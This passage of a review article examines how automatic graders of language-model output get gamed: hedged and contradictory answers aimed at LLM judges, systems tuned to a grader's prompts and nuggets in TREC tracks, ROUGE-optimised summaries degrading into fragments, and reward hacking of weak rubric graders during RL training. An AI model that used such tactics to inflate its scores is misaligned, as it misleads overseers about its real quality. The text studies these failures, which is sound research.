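- Hedged: a vague answer that mentions several possibilities if the model is unsure.
- Contradictory: an answer with the seemingly correct option near the start and a wrong one near the end, presented as equally valid.

An answer of the last kind might say that Madrid is the capital of Spain and then say that Barcelona is. Four language models graded the answers, first as right or wrong and then on a scale from 0 to 1.

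The attacks mostly failed. Verbose, hedged and contradictory answers generally scored lower than ordinary ones, usually by a statistically significant margin. The stated exception is Gemma-2-2B, the smallest grader, on GPQA Diamond. It also gave far higher scores there than the other graders did, sometimes marking every answer in a group as correct, so it seems to have been a poor grader of any style of answer.

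The detailed results for hedged answers on GPQA Diamond are less uniform. Hedging raised the average score in 12 of 32 comparisons, eight of them with graders other than Gemma-2-2B. The effects were small, at most 0.3 standard deviations, and each comparison used only about 100 questions, so many of the effects could be due to chance. But when graders could give partial credit, hedging raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score in seven of eight comparisons and GPT-4.1 mini's in none. Qwen2.5-7B is probably weaker on such hard questions, so it had fewer points to lose by hedging. Partial credit may therefore reward answers that hide gaps in a model's knowledge.

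Khatore and colleagues also report how often an attacked answer scored higher than the ordinary answer to the same question. Hedged answers did so in at most 9 per cent of cases with right-or-wrong grading, but in 13 to 49 per cent with partial credit. The second range overstates the danger because it includes any increase, however small, and leaves out the answers whose scores fell.

No people graded the answers, so the study cannot show whether the lower scores were fair, though many probably were. In one physics example, the ordinary answer gave a precise factor of 1/9, while the hedged answer described the wavelengths only as typically shorter, often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number. The penalty for verbose answers is harder to interpret, because the longer answers may have included more mistakes, or the graders may have missed a correct answer among the extra sentences.

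The result applies best to questions with one short answer, and it probably doesn't carry over to nugget recall. A grader that compares the whole answer with the key "Madrid" can reject an answer that also names Barcelona, but a nugget grader that only checks whether the answer contains "Madrid is the capital" could give it full credit.

The attacks were also simple. Each used one fixed prompt for every question, and none was tailored to a particular grader. Khatore and colleagues themselves call for tests with optimised attacks. Clarke and Dietz point out that other language-model graders have given high marks to text that is useless to the reader.

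### A run designed for the grader

The next two attacks concern retrieved passages rather than written answers, but their results can be compared with human judgements. TREC's 2024 RAG track used a language-model grader called UMBRELA to label how relevant each passage was to a query. Clarke and Dietz's example of deliberate gaming, a run from a University of Waterloo team, placed 5th of 75 under UMBRELA but 28th under the human assessors.

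The team pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt. GPT-4o then compared the highest-graded passages in pairs, and the team ranked the passages mainly by these comparisons. The team did not use UMBRELA's own labels, so imitating the grader was enough to raise scores.

A second run from the same team reordered the passages in the organisers' baseline run by a language model's relevance grades. It placed 4th with the assessors and 3rd with UMBRELA, where the baseline would have placed 9th and 7th. Using something like the grader inside a system can therefore bring a real improvement, and only the human judgements distinguish this run from the first. These are single runs judged on 27 queries, so the exact places are uncertain, but the first run's drop from 5th to 28th is large.

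### When every system contains the grader

Circularity means using a grader, or something close to it, inside the system being graded. To simulate what could happen if every team did this, Clarke and Dietz reordered every run in the track by UMBRELA's labels.

A small example shows what reordering does. Suppose a system returns four passages in the order A, B, C, D.

| Passage | Grader's label | Assessors' label |
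|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 3 |

The track's measure, NDCG, gives more credit to relevant passages near the top. In its simplest form, it divides each label by the logarithm of the passage's position plus one, adds up the results, and divides the total by the highest total that any order of the passages could reach:

NDCG = Σ labelᵢ / log₂(i + 1), divided by the same sum for the ideal order

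In the original order, the system scores 0.79 with the grader's labels and 0.87 with the assessors'. Sorting by the grader's labels gives the order B, D, A, C. This raises the score with the grader's labels to a perfect 1, because the order is by definition ideal for those labels. The score with the assessors' labels rises only to 0.93.

The simulation produced both effects on a large scale. Human-judged quality improved consistently, so a developer would have good reason to add this step, but agreement between the grader and the assessors fell.

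| Systems compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, reordered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Among the top 60, the number of wrongly ordered pairs more than doubled, but among the top 20 it rose only from about 47 to 53 out of 190. Most of the disagreement at the top therefore existed before any system used the grader, and circularity disrupted the order more further down the ranking.

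The tau of −0.40 is the most striking figure but also the least reliable, because it rests on only ten pairs. The grader put seven of them in the wrong order, and a random ranking would do at least as badly about a quarter of the time.

Some of the fall in tau may come from noise in the assessors' own ranking, since there were only 27 queries and the runs were so similar. Reordering every run by the same labels makes the runs more alike, and the twelve that UMBRELA scored above 0.95 were within 0.04 of one another under human judgement. Noise of this kind is too small to explain UMBRELA's inflated scores, which were more than 0.2 above the human ones.

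The simulation is an extreme case, because every system used exactly the labels it was later graded on. Other studies suggest that a looser relationship between system and grader is enough to cause bias. Clarke and Dietz cite *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) as the first experimental evidence that language-model graders substantially favour systems that use language models to rank passages.

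*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) measures the effect more closely. It uses re-rankers, models built to reorder search results, as graders of search systems that themselves use re-rankers. These graders gave the highest scores to their own re-ranker and the next highest to re-rankers from the same family. Since each grader put its own model first, their rankings cannot all be right. Yet in roughly 40 to 50 per cent of cases these graders performed better than UMBRELA. Good agreement with assessors therefore does not guarantee that a grader will score related models fairly.

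### Crucible

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of circularity on written answers. They built Crucible, a system that writes reports with citations, and measured how much its scores rose as they gave it more information about the grader. The grader was Auto-ARGUE, which checks nuggets and citations for RAGTIME.

The test used 19 report requests from a 2024 pilot task at TREC's NeuCLIR track, and documents in Chinese, Russian and Persian with English translations. Assessors had read the documents and written 10 to 20 nuggets per request, as questions with correct answers, without help from a language model. If a language model had written the nuggets, a system could easily reproduce them by running a similar program.

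Crucible works in four steps:

1. It retrieves documents and has a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, write its own nuggets from them.
2. It searches the documents for passages that answer each nugget.
3. It condenses each passage into one sentence and cites the document it came from.
4. It picks the best sentences for each nugget and joins them into a report.

Crucible's own nuggets often overlap with the assessors' nuggets. For a request about the weedkiller Roundup, it generated a nugget about how many cases Roundup's maker, Bayer, had lost. The resulting sentence gave the number of cases and also mentioned what the complainants alleged, which was the subject of one of the assessors' nuggets. Another Crucible nugget, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, directly matched one of the assessors' nuggets.

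Dietz and colleagues then gave Crucible two kinds of inside information. The first was the wording of Auto-ARGUE's prompts, which Crucible used to check whether a document supported its sentence and whether the sentence covered its nugget. It discarded sentences that failed before assembling the report. The second was the assessors' nuggets, which replaced the ones Crucible would have generated.

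| Inside information | Effect on Auto-ARGUE's scores |
|---|---|
| Citation prompt | citation support up 18 to 20% |
| Nugget prompt, applied to sentences | nuggets per sentence up 11 to 140%, depending on report length |
| Nugget prompt, applied to source passages | citation support up 24 to 33% |
| Assessors' nuggets | nugget recall up 44 to 59% |
| Prompts and nuggets together | scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures |

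The four measures are nugget recall, nuggets per sentence, the share of sentences that contain a nugget, and the share of citations that support their sentence. Access to the prompts alone usually lowered nugget recall slightly, because the filters only remove sentences.

A bug affected these figures by leaving out part of Crucible's prompt for extracting sentences. A companion paper, *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives results with the full prompt. There, filtering with Auto-ARGUE's prompts raised citation support from 0.595 to 0.932, while nugget recall fell from 0.584 to 0.562. The bug therefore did not cause the filters' effect, and the effect on citations was larger without it.

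*Insider Knowledge* also claims that knowing what a grader measures is enough to raise scores, because Crucible beat GINGER, a similar system designed for a different track and grader. In the companion paper, where both used the same language model, Crucible's nugget recall was 0.584 and GINGER's was 0.167. This is weaker evidence than the filter experiments, because the two systems differ in many ways besides their developers' knowledge of the grader, and Crucible may be the better system for other reasons.

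### How filtering inflates a score

Crucible and Auto-ARGUE used the same language model and prompts, so a mistake that let a sentence through the filter was likely to happen again in grading. Suppose that documents support 60 of a system's 100 sentences, and that the model wrongly rejects 10 per cent of supported sentences and wrongly accepts 30 per cent of unsupported ones. It then accepts 54 supported and 12 unsupported sentences, so the system's automatic score is 0.66.

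If the system discards the rejected sentences before submission, 66 remain. The same model accepts all of them again, so the automatic score is 1. The true share of supported sentences also rises, from 0.60 to 54/66, or 0.82. A different grader with the same error rates but independent mistakes would give the filtered report about 0.79. Filtering improves the citations in this example, but the original grader can no longer measure by how much or detect any of the remaining errors.

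A report built around the assessors' nuggets, by contrast, probably does contain most of what they wanted, so a nugget recall of 0.97 could describe the report accurately. But that score is little evidence of how well the system would do on a new request, for which it would have no list. Dietz and colleagues tested only the extreme case of perfect knowledge. They did not measure how much a system gains from guessing, say, half the nuggets, which is more likely to happen by accident.

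### Human judgements of Crucible

Dietz and colleagues regard the near-perfect scores as artefacts, but they had little human evidence for this. They compared by eye two reports on a single request, one from the basic version of Crucible and one from the version with both kinds of inside information. They could not agree which report had more relevant facts. The basic one gave a wider range of figures on court cases and settlements, while the other named the parties more clearly, and one team member found its citations more trustworthy. The experiment therefore shows that inside information raises scores sharply, but not how much of the rise is false.

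The companion paper reports that, from an informal look at the output, Dietz and colleagues believed the original citations had not been wrong and the filter mainly favoured passages that stated the support more clearly. If so, the grader scored the unfiltered reports too low, and the rise from 0.595 to 0.932 overstates the improvement. They also acknowledge that they had worked closely with Auto-ARGUE's developers and NeuCLIR's organisers, and that circularity may explain the near-perfect citation scores.

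*Insider Knowledge* includes early results from TREC 2025 as further evidence. At RAGTIME, filtering raised Crucible's automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored about the same. In the RAG track, where people checked the citations, different versions scored from 0.59 to 0.80. Dietz and colleagues conclude that this exposes a weakness in the grader. But the two tracks used different requests, documents and scoring rules, so the contrast could have other causes.

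The overview of RAGTIME by Lawrie and colleagues allows a better comparison, because it gives both automatic and human scores for the same runs. Ten runs from a team at Johns Hopkins University, where several of Crucible's developers work, have names beginning with "cru" and are almost certainly versions of Crucible. Across the nine that have both scores, citations supported an average of 93 per cent of sentences according to Auto-ARGUE and 56 per cent according to human assessors.

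That gap is weaker evidence of circularity than it first appears, because Auto-ARGUE scored nearly all runs higher than human judges did. The average difference was 0.37 for the nine Crucible runs and 0.31 for the other 37 multilingual runs (0.34 without four very weak ones). Crucible runs also took seven of the top eight places for citation support under human judgement, so their high automatic scores were partly deserved.

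A language model supplied about a third of the citation labels counted as human in these figures, and the overview does not record which runs used the filter. One of the nine runs has an automatic score of 0.827 and a human score of 0.487. Its automatic score matches the 0.83 that Dietz and colleagues give for Crucible without the filter. The run with the most similar name scored 0.946 and 0.541. If these are the unfiltered and filtered versions, filtering raised the human score too, but by a little less than half as much as the automatic score.

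Auto-ARGUE did not help choose among the other eight runs, all of which it scored above 0.9. It ordered 12 of their 28 pairs as the human scores did and 15 the other way, with one tie. A developer who picked the run with the highest automatic score, 0.961, would have got the fourth-best human score, 0.559. The run with the best human score, 0.643, ranked seventh of the eight on the automatic score.

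## Selection and training experiments with overlap metrics

Someone who knows how ROUGE works can deliberately write a useless answer that scores well, but selection and training can find such answers only by trial and error. To test whether they do, several groups have selected or trained for high overlap scores and then had people or another grader judge the output. Strong optimisation of ROUGE made summaries worse, while BLEU worked almost as well as a learned reward model on general instructions. Both results make sense if rewarding overlap mainly makes a model's answers more like the reference answers, which helps only when the references are better than what the model already writes.

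### How an overlap score becomes a training signal

Ordinary training calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the error, then shifts the weights in the direction that reduces it. This fails for ROUGE and BLEU because they depend only on the finished words. A small change in the weights usually leaves the words the same, and when a word does change, the score jumps.

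The probability the model gives to an answer does change smoothly, so reinforcement learning adjusts that instead. The program scores several sampled answers against the key, then changes the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

Most of the recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others sampled for the same question:

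advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / SD of the group's scores

Suppose four answers have ROUGE-L scores of 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30. The mean is 0.25 and the SD is 0.036, so the advantages are −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. Training makes the last answer much more likely and the first much less likely. Scores of 0.245, 0.249, 0.251 and 0.255 would give the same advantages, so a trivial difference in wording can have as much influence as a large difference in content. A metric used in GRPO therefore has to rank answers to the same question correctly, and the agreement studies found ROUGE weakest at this.

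### ROUGE as a target for summaries

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a neural network to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They compared three versions:

- Likelihood only: the model learned to predict each next word of the human-written summary.
- ROUGE only: starting from the likelihood model, the program sampled a summary and compared its ROUGE-L score with that of the summary the model produced by always picking the most probable word. If the sampled summary scored higher, it became likelier.
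- Mixed: the model trained on a weighted sum of the two objectives.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10, with five workers rating each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
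| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE-only model had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst human ratings for both content and style. One of its summaries, of an article about a motor race, ends with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the likelihood model's summary of the same article. Fragments like these probably match a few more words of the reference summary, and ROUGE does not penalise broken grammar. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

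The mixed model improved on the likelihood model in both ROUGE and human ratings, although the ratings rose by only about 0.3 points. The likelihood objective may have kept the mixed model's sentences whole. It may also have weakened the optimisation for ROUGE, since the mixed model gained only about half as much ROUGE-1 as the ROUGE-only model.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of optimisation by applying best-of-n selection, with n up to 2,048, to a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts. They selected summaries either by ROUGE against the poster's own summary or by learned reward models. As n grew, summary quality, as judged by people, peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models, and then declined much faster.

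The comparison between ROUGE and the reward models was somewhat uneven. The reward models were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons by labellers hired for the same project, so they had a good chance of learning those labellers' preferences. ROUGE had only one reference summary per post, written by a Reddit user, and the labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to these references 61 per cent of the time. The reward models were also vulnerable to over-optimisation. When Stiennon and colleagues trained hard against an early version, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preference.

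They also found that ROUGE's agreement with people declined as the models improved. ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57 per cent of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50 per cent of the time, which is chance, on pairs from the model trained on human feedback. The reward models' agreement on the latter pairs was still 62 per cent. Nobody had optimised those summaries for ROUGE, so a measured agreement rate can stop being accurate simply because the models improve.

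Both studies concern short summaries. The news summaries averaged 53 tokens (words or parts of words), and the Reddit summaries had at most 48. The general danger carries over to answers, because the program samples and scores them in the same way, but the size of the damage and the point at which it begins do not. A source text limits what a good summary can contain, so a single key is probably a better guide to summaries than to answers to open questions. But modern language models write much more fluently than the 2017 network, and training is less likely to reduce their output to fragments.

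### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

The best evidence in favour of overlap rewards comes from Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*. They first checked how often BLEU agreed with Chatbot Arena users on about 900 pairs of answers. The questions had no reference answers, so they had strong language models write some. With five reference answers per question, BLEU agreed with users 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 to 77.6 per cent for two learned reward models and 65.1 per cent for always choosing the longer answer.

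Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the key. A single key from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72 per cent agreement, but one from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, gave only 60.9 per cent. Weak keys therefore probably explain part of ROUGE's poor result in Xu and colleagues' expert comparisons, which used other Reddit answers as keys.

For training, Chang and colleagues assembled 50,000 instructions with existing answers, mostly for writing tasks. People had written 45 per cent of these answers, and language models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. Each starting model answered all the instructions, and the researchers kept the 5,000 on which its BLEU score was lowest. They then trained the model on those 5,000 with GRPO, sampling eight answers per instruction.

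They compared BLEU with a learned reward model, random rewards, and supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the keys word by word. The table shows average scores on four general instruction-following benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
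| Supervised, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's own instruction-trained version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Using BLEU as the reward improved all three models, and the runs with random rewards show that GRPO alone does not explain the gains. But supervised training for the same number of steps beat BLEU on both Qwen models and nearly tied with it on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between such different methods is entirely fair. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from having good reference answers, which a developer could also use without any overlap score.

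The choice of instructions also mattered. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 instructions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 after training on those with the lowest initial BLEU scores, 40.7 on a random selection, and 33.4 on those with the highest scores, slightly below its starting score. The low-scoring instructions probably included many that the starting model had failed to follow at all. When asked for headlines about renewable energy, for example, it produced a programming exercise about counting fruit. Word overlap can easily distinguish that from a real attempt at headlines, but two competent attempts would be much harder to rank.

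In a small human evaluation, two co-authors compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 instructions, without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU model's answer better or tied in 67.5 per cent of cases. The other did so in 52.5 per cent, and so preferred the reward-model-trained version in 47.5 per cent. These results suggest that the two rewards work roughly equally well. People did not compare the BLEU model with its starting point or with the supervised models, so the evidence for those comparisons comes entirely from automatic graders.

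One automatic check extracted factual claims from long answers, searched the web for support, and combined the share of supported claims with their number into a score. On questions from the forum AskHistorians, the BLEU-trained model scored 54.2, the one trained with a reward model 50.5 and the supervised one 51.4. On LongFact, another question set, the scores were 89.0, 87.0 and 81.6, in the same order. So BLEU training did not make these answers less factual than the alternatives did, although the check doesn't test whether an answer addresses the question.

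### ROUGE as a reward for long answers

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They used GRPO to train two small, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on about 29,500 questions and tasks. The reference answers averaged 185 words and came from Reddit's ELI5 forum, from Alpaca, whose answers were written by an older OpenAI model, and from LongForm, which uses existing documents as answers to machine-written instructions.

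The researchers compared four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, and PrefBERT, their own grader with 150 million parameters. They trained PrefBERT on about 19,000 examples, each with a reference answer, a model answer and a quality rating from 1 to 5. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers on the same scale, and four of the researchers rated answers to 150 of the test questions without seeing the models' names. The table gives the results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

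| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Supervised | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the model lower after training on ROUGE-L, and the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell further, from 3.21 to 2.62. Human raters scored the ROUGE-L model slightly above the starting model overall, but their overall figures are hard to reconcile with their ratings for the separate collections. The PrefBERT model's overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three collections (3.5 to 3.6), which is impossible for an ordinary average. A simple average of the three would be 3.55 for the PrefBERT model, 3.27 for the starting model and 3.20 for the ROUGE-L model.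 The safest reading is that people saw little change from ROUGE-L training and some improvement from PrefBERT training.

ROUGE-L also rose by only about 0.05 during training. Li and colleagues suggest that the differences in score were too small to teach the model anything useful. However, GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so small differences do not in themselves weaken the signal. ROUGE-L may have risen so little because the differences depended mostly on accidents of wording, which a model can't learn to predict from the question.

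An earlier draft of *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Liang, Li and colleagues, compares two answers to a request for a 66-word appeal to save a television series. One ran to 688 words and got a human rating of 1, and the other had 58 words and got a 4. Their ROUGE-L scores were 0.06 and 0.08, which Liang and colleagues regard as a failure to distinguish them. Yet GRPO would have favoured the better answer, because the size of the gap doesn't matter when there are only two answers. BERTScore gave the bad answer 0.82 and the good one 0.80, so with that reward GRPO would have favoured the bad one just as strongly.

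### Why the results differ

The two recent studies used different metrics, but that is probably not the main reason their results differ. Both also tried BERTScore. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, with five keys per instruction, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's benchmark average from 34.3 to 44.2, the same gain as BLEU. In the PrefBERT study, it lowered GPT-4's ratings of both models, so something about the setting must have changed its effect.

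Some evidence suggests that BLEU is a better reward than ROUGE. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compares BLEU, METEOR (another overlap metric) and several versions of ROUGE as rewards for training a model to answer spoken questions. Training on a metric gave the best results on that metric, usually with worse results on the others, and training on BLEU gave the best average. But this is an average of automatic scores, so it doesn't show which answers people would prefer.

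The quality of the keys relative to the starting model's answers is a better explanation. Supervised training roughly tests this, because it teaches the model to write like the keys. It improved all three models in Chang and colleagues' study. In the PrefBERT study it made both models much worse, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to casual and sometimes incorrect Reddit answers. According to automatic graders, training with overlap rewards moved all five models in the same direction as supervised training, though usually less far.

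The starting models differed too. Chang and colleagues used models without the developer's instruction training, and training with BLEU raised their scores only part of the way to those of the instruction-trained versions. The PrefBERT study started with instruction-trained models, which could get worse by imitating mediocre keys. Neither team trained both kinds of model on both sets of keys, so the effects of key quality and starting strength can't be separated.

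The best available model does not necessarily write the best reference answers for training. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 instructions with one reference answer each, it scored 34.6 with answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to its starting score, and 42.9 with answers from o4-mini. Gemini's answers averaged about 670 tokens, but training cut Qwen's own answers off at 512, and this mismatch may have distorted the comparison. Across five sources of reference answers, BLEU's agreement with human judgments correlated at only 0.34 with the quality of the trained model. Five data points are too few for a firm estimate, but they give no reason to choose a reward solely by how well it agrees with people.

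Poor keys can't account for everything in the older studies either. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a CNN or Daily Mail article to the human-written summary, which sometimes left out a main point or added facts missing from the article. Paulus and colleagues trained on summaries from the same source, so poor keys could explain a loss of relevance. But the keys did not contain strings of broken sentences, and the likelihood model trained on them wrote much more readable text, so those fragments were a true exploit of ROUGE.

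Over-optimisation is unlikely to explain why ROUGE failed where BLEU succeeded. The PrefBERT study did train for longer, sampling roughly 118,000 answers against 40,000 in the main BLEU runs, but ROUGE-L had barely risen by the end. It is less clear whether BLEU would also fail with more training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 after BLEU training on 1,000 difficult instructions and 44.6 after training on 5,000. With the learned reward model, the corresponding scores were 44.1 and 45.9. These are single runs, so the differences may be noise. Nobody has tracked human ratings over a long run of BLEU training, which would be needed to find a peak like the one Gao and colleagues found for learned rewards.

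The choice of judge can also change the conclusion. In the PrefBERT study, GPT-4 rated the model trained on the general reward model highest among the trained models. That model's answers had grown to 710 words on average, and people ranked it second to last. The BLEU results rely heavily on a similar judge, but a preference for length can't explain BLEU's advantage over one pass of supervised training on the Qwen models, because the supervised models' answers were even longer. The gain over the starting models also seems unlikely to be entirely false, because those models sometimes failed badly to follow instructions.

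### Evidence from machine translation

Translation researchers have been optimising overlap scores for much longer. Chang and colleagues report that earlier attempts to train translation systems directly on BLEU led to unstable training and degraded output. They credit their own success to stronger starting models, better reference answers and better algorithms.

Metrics that agree well with human judgement are also not always the best ones to optimise. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tuned a translation system on several metrics and had people judge the output. TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into a reference translation, correlated well with human judgement, yet people tended to prefer the systems tuned on BLEU. The systems tested had a limited set of adjustable parts, so the ranking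 of metrics may not hold for language models.

Many translation systems now use an automatic metric to choose among candidate outputs, which is a form of best-of-n. The organisers of WMT, a yearly evaluation of translation systems, warned in 2025 that their preliminary automatic ranking might be biased towards such systems. They based the official ranking on human evaluation.

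## Training experiments with rubrics and language-model graders

Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on questions that have no single right answer. Models trained this way usually score higher on rubrics, even when the rubrics and graders were not used in training. It is less clear whether their answers are better overall. In one large experiment, language models judging without a rubric mostly preferred the model's answers from before training, but in another, human experts preferred the trained model's answers.

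### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger language model used a reference answer to write a rubric, usually of seven or eight criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, Qwen wrote 16 answers to each question and GPT-4o-mini graded them with the rubric. The training algorithm, GRPO, then reinforced the answers that scored above the average of the 16.

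In the explicit version of the method, the reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An answer earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake it describes.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. The table applies a shortened form of the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A recommends 150 mEq and warns against rapid correction but shows no calculation. Answer B calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it.

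| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Explains what the base deficit indicates | 0.3 | no | yes |
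| Mentions the risk of rapid correction | 0.9 | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | **0.49** | **0.38** |

Answer A correctly scores higher. But the fourth criterion has two parts, and B meets only the first. If a careless grader gives B credit for the whole criterion, B's reward rises to 0.51, above A's, and training then makes the risky recommendation more likely.

The implicit version did best overall. In this version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, so nobody has to fix the weights in advance.

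### Gains on benchmarks

Gunjal and colleagues also trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions with physician-written rubrics and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in this comparison are implicit.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark out of 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
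| Machine-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by nearly 8 points, and turning it into a rubric added about 4 more. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well as the reference answer alone. Generic criteria, such as conciseness, worked less well than criteria written for the question.

GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the HealthBench scores, so the trained models may have learned to produce answers that this grader in particular scores highly. This is less of a concern for GPQA Diamond, whose multiple-choice questions have known answers. Training with rubrics beat training with plain marks on that benchmark by up to 7 per cent in relative terms. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, also describes an experiment in which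 combining rubric rewards on open questions with exact checking on closed ones did better than either reward alone.

### Weak and strong training graders

GPT-4o-mini is cheap, which matters when a training run needs many thousands of verdicts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much quality is lost when the grader is weak. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one main run with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader (weak) and one with gpt-oss-120b (strong), four in total.

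A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its verdicts never affected the training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92 per cent in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded answers to 300 test questions in each field. They looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training grader marked as met now but not 25 steps earlier, and asked how many of them the panel rejected:

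wrongly credited share = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

| Run | Wrongly credited share |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak grader | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong grader | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong grader | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures are conservative by the panel's standard, because all three panel models had to reject a criterion for it to count as wrongly credited. But the wrongly credited share can rise even if the model exploits the grader no more than before. Suppose a noisy grader gives 20 false new credits at every check, while the number of genuine new credits falls from 30 to 10 as the model runs out of easy improvements. The share then rises from 40 to 67 per cent.

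Other results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. With the weak grader, the training score kept rising steeply after the panel's score had levelled off. In the medical run, the panel's score went from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. A separate test on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, gave a similar picture:

| Training grader | Start | Peak | Step 450 |
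|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 21.4% | 29.3% (step 200) | 27.7% |
| Strong | 21.4% | 31.9% (step 350) | 31.6% |

The weak grader therefore led to a lower peak and a later decline, though most of the gain survived. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25 per cent of the gain, but their published scores give about 19 per cent. They did only one run of each kind, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

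The problem persisted when the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these models higher scores, but the wrongly credited share again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

### Three kinds of grading error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader judged a criterion met but every member of the panel judged it unmet. GPT-5.4 described each failure in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The bicarbonate question can illustrate all three.

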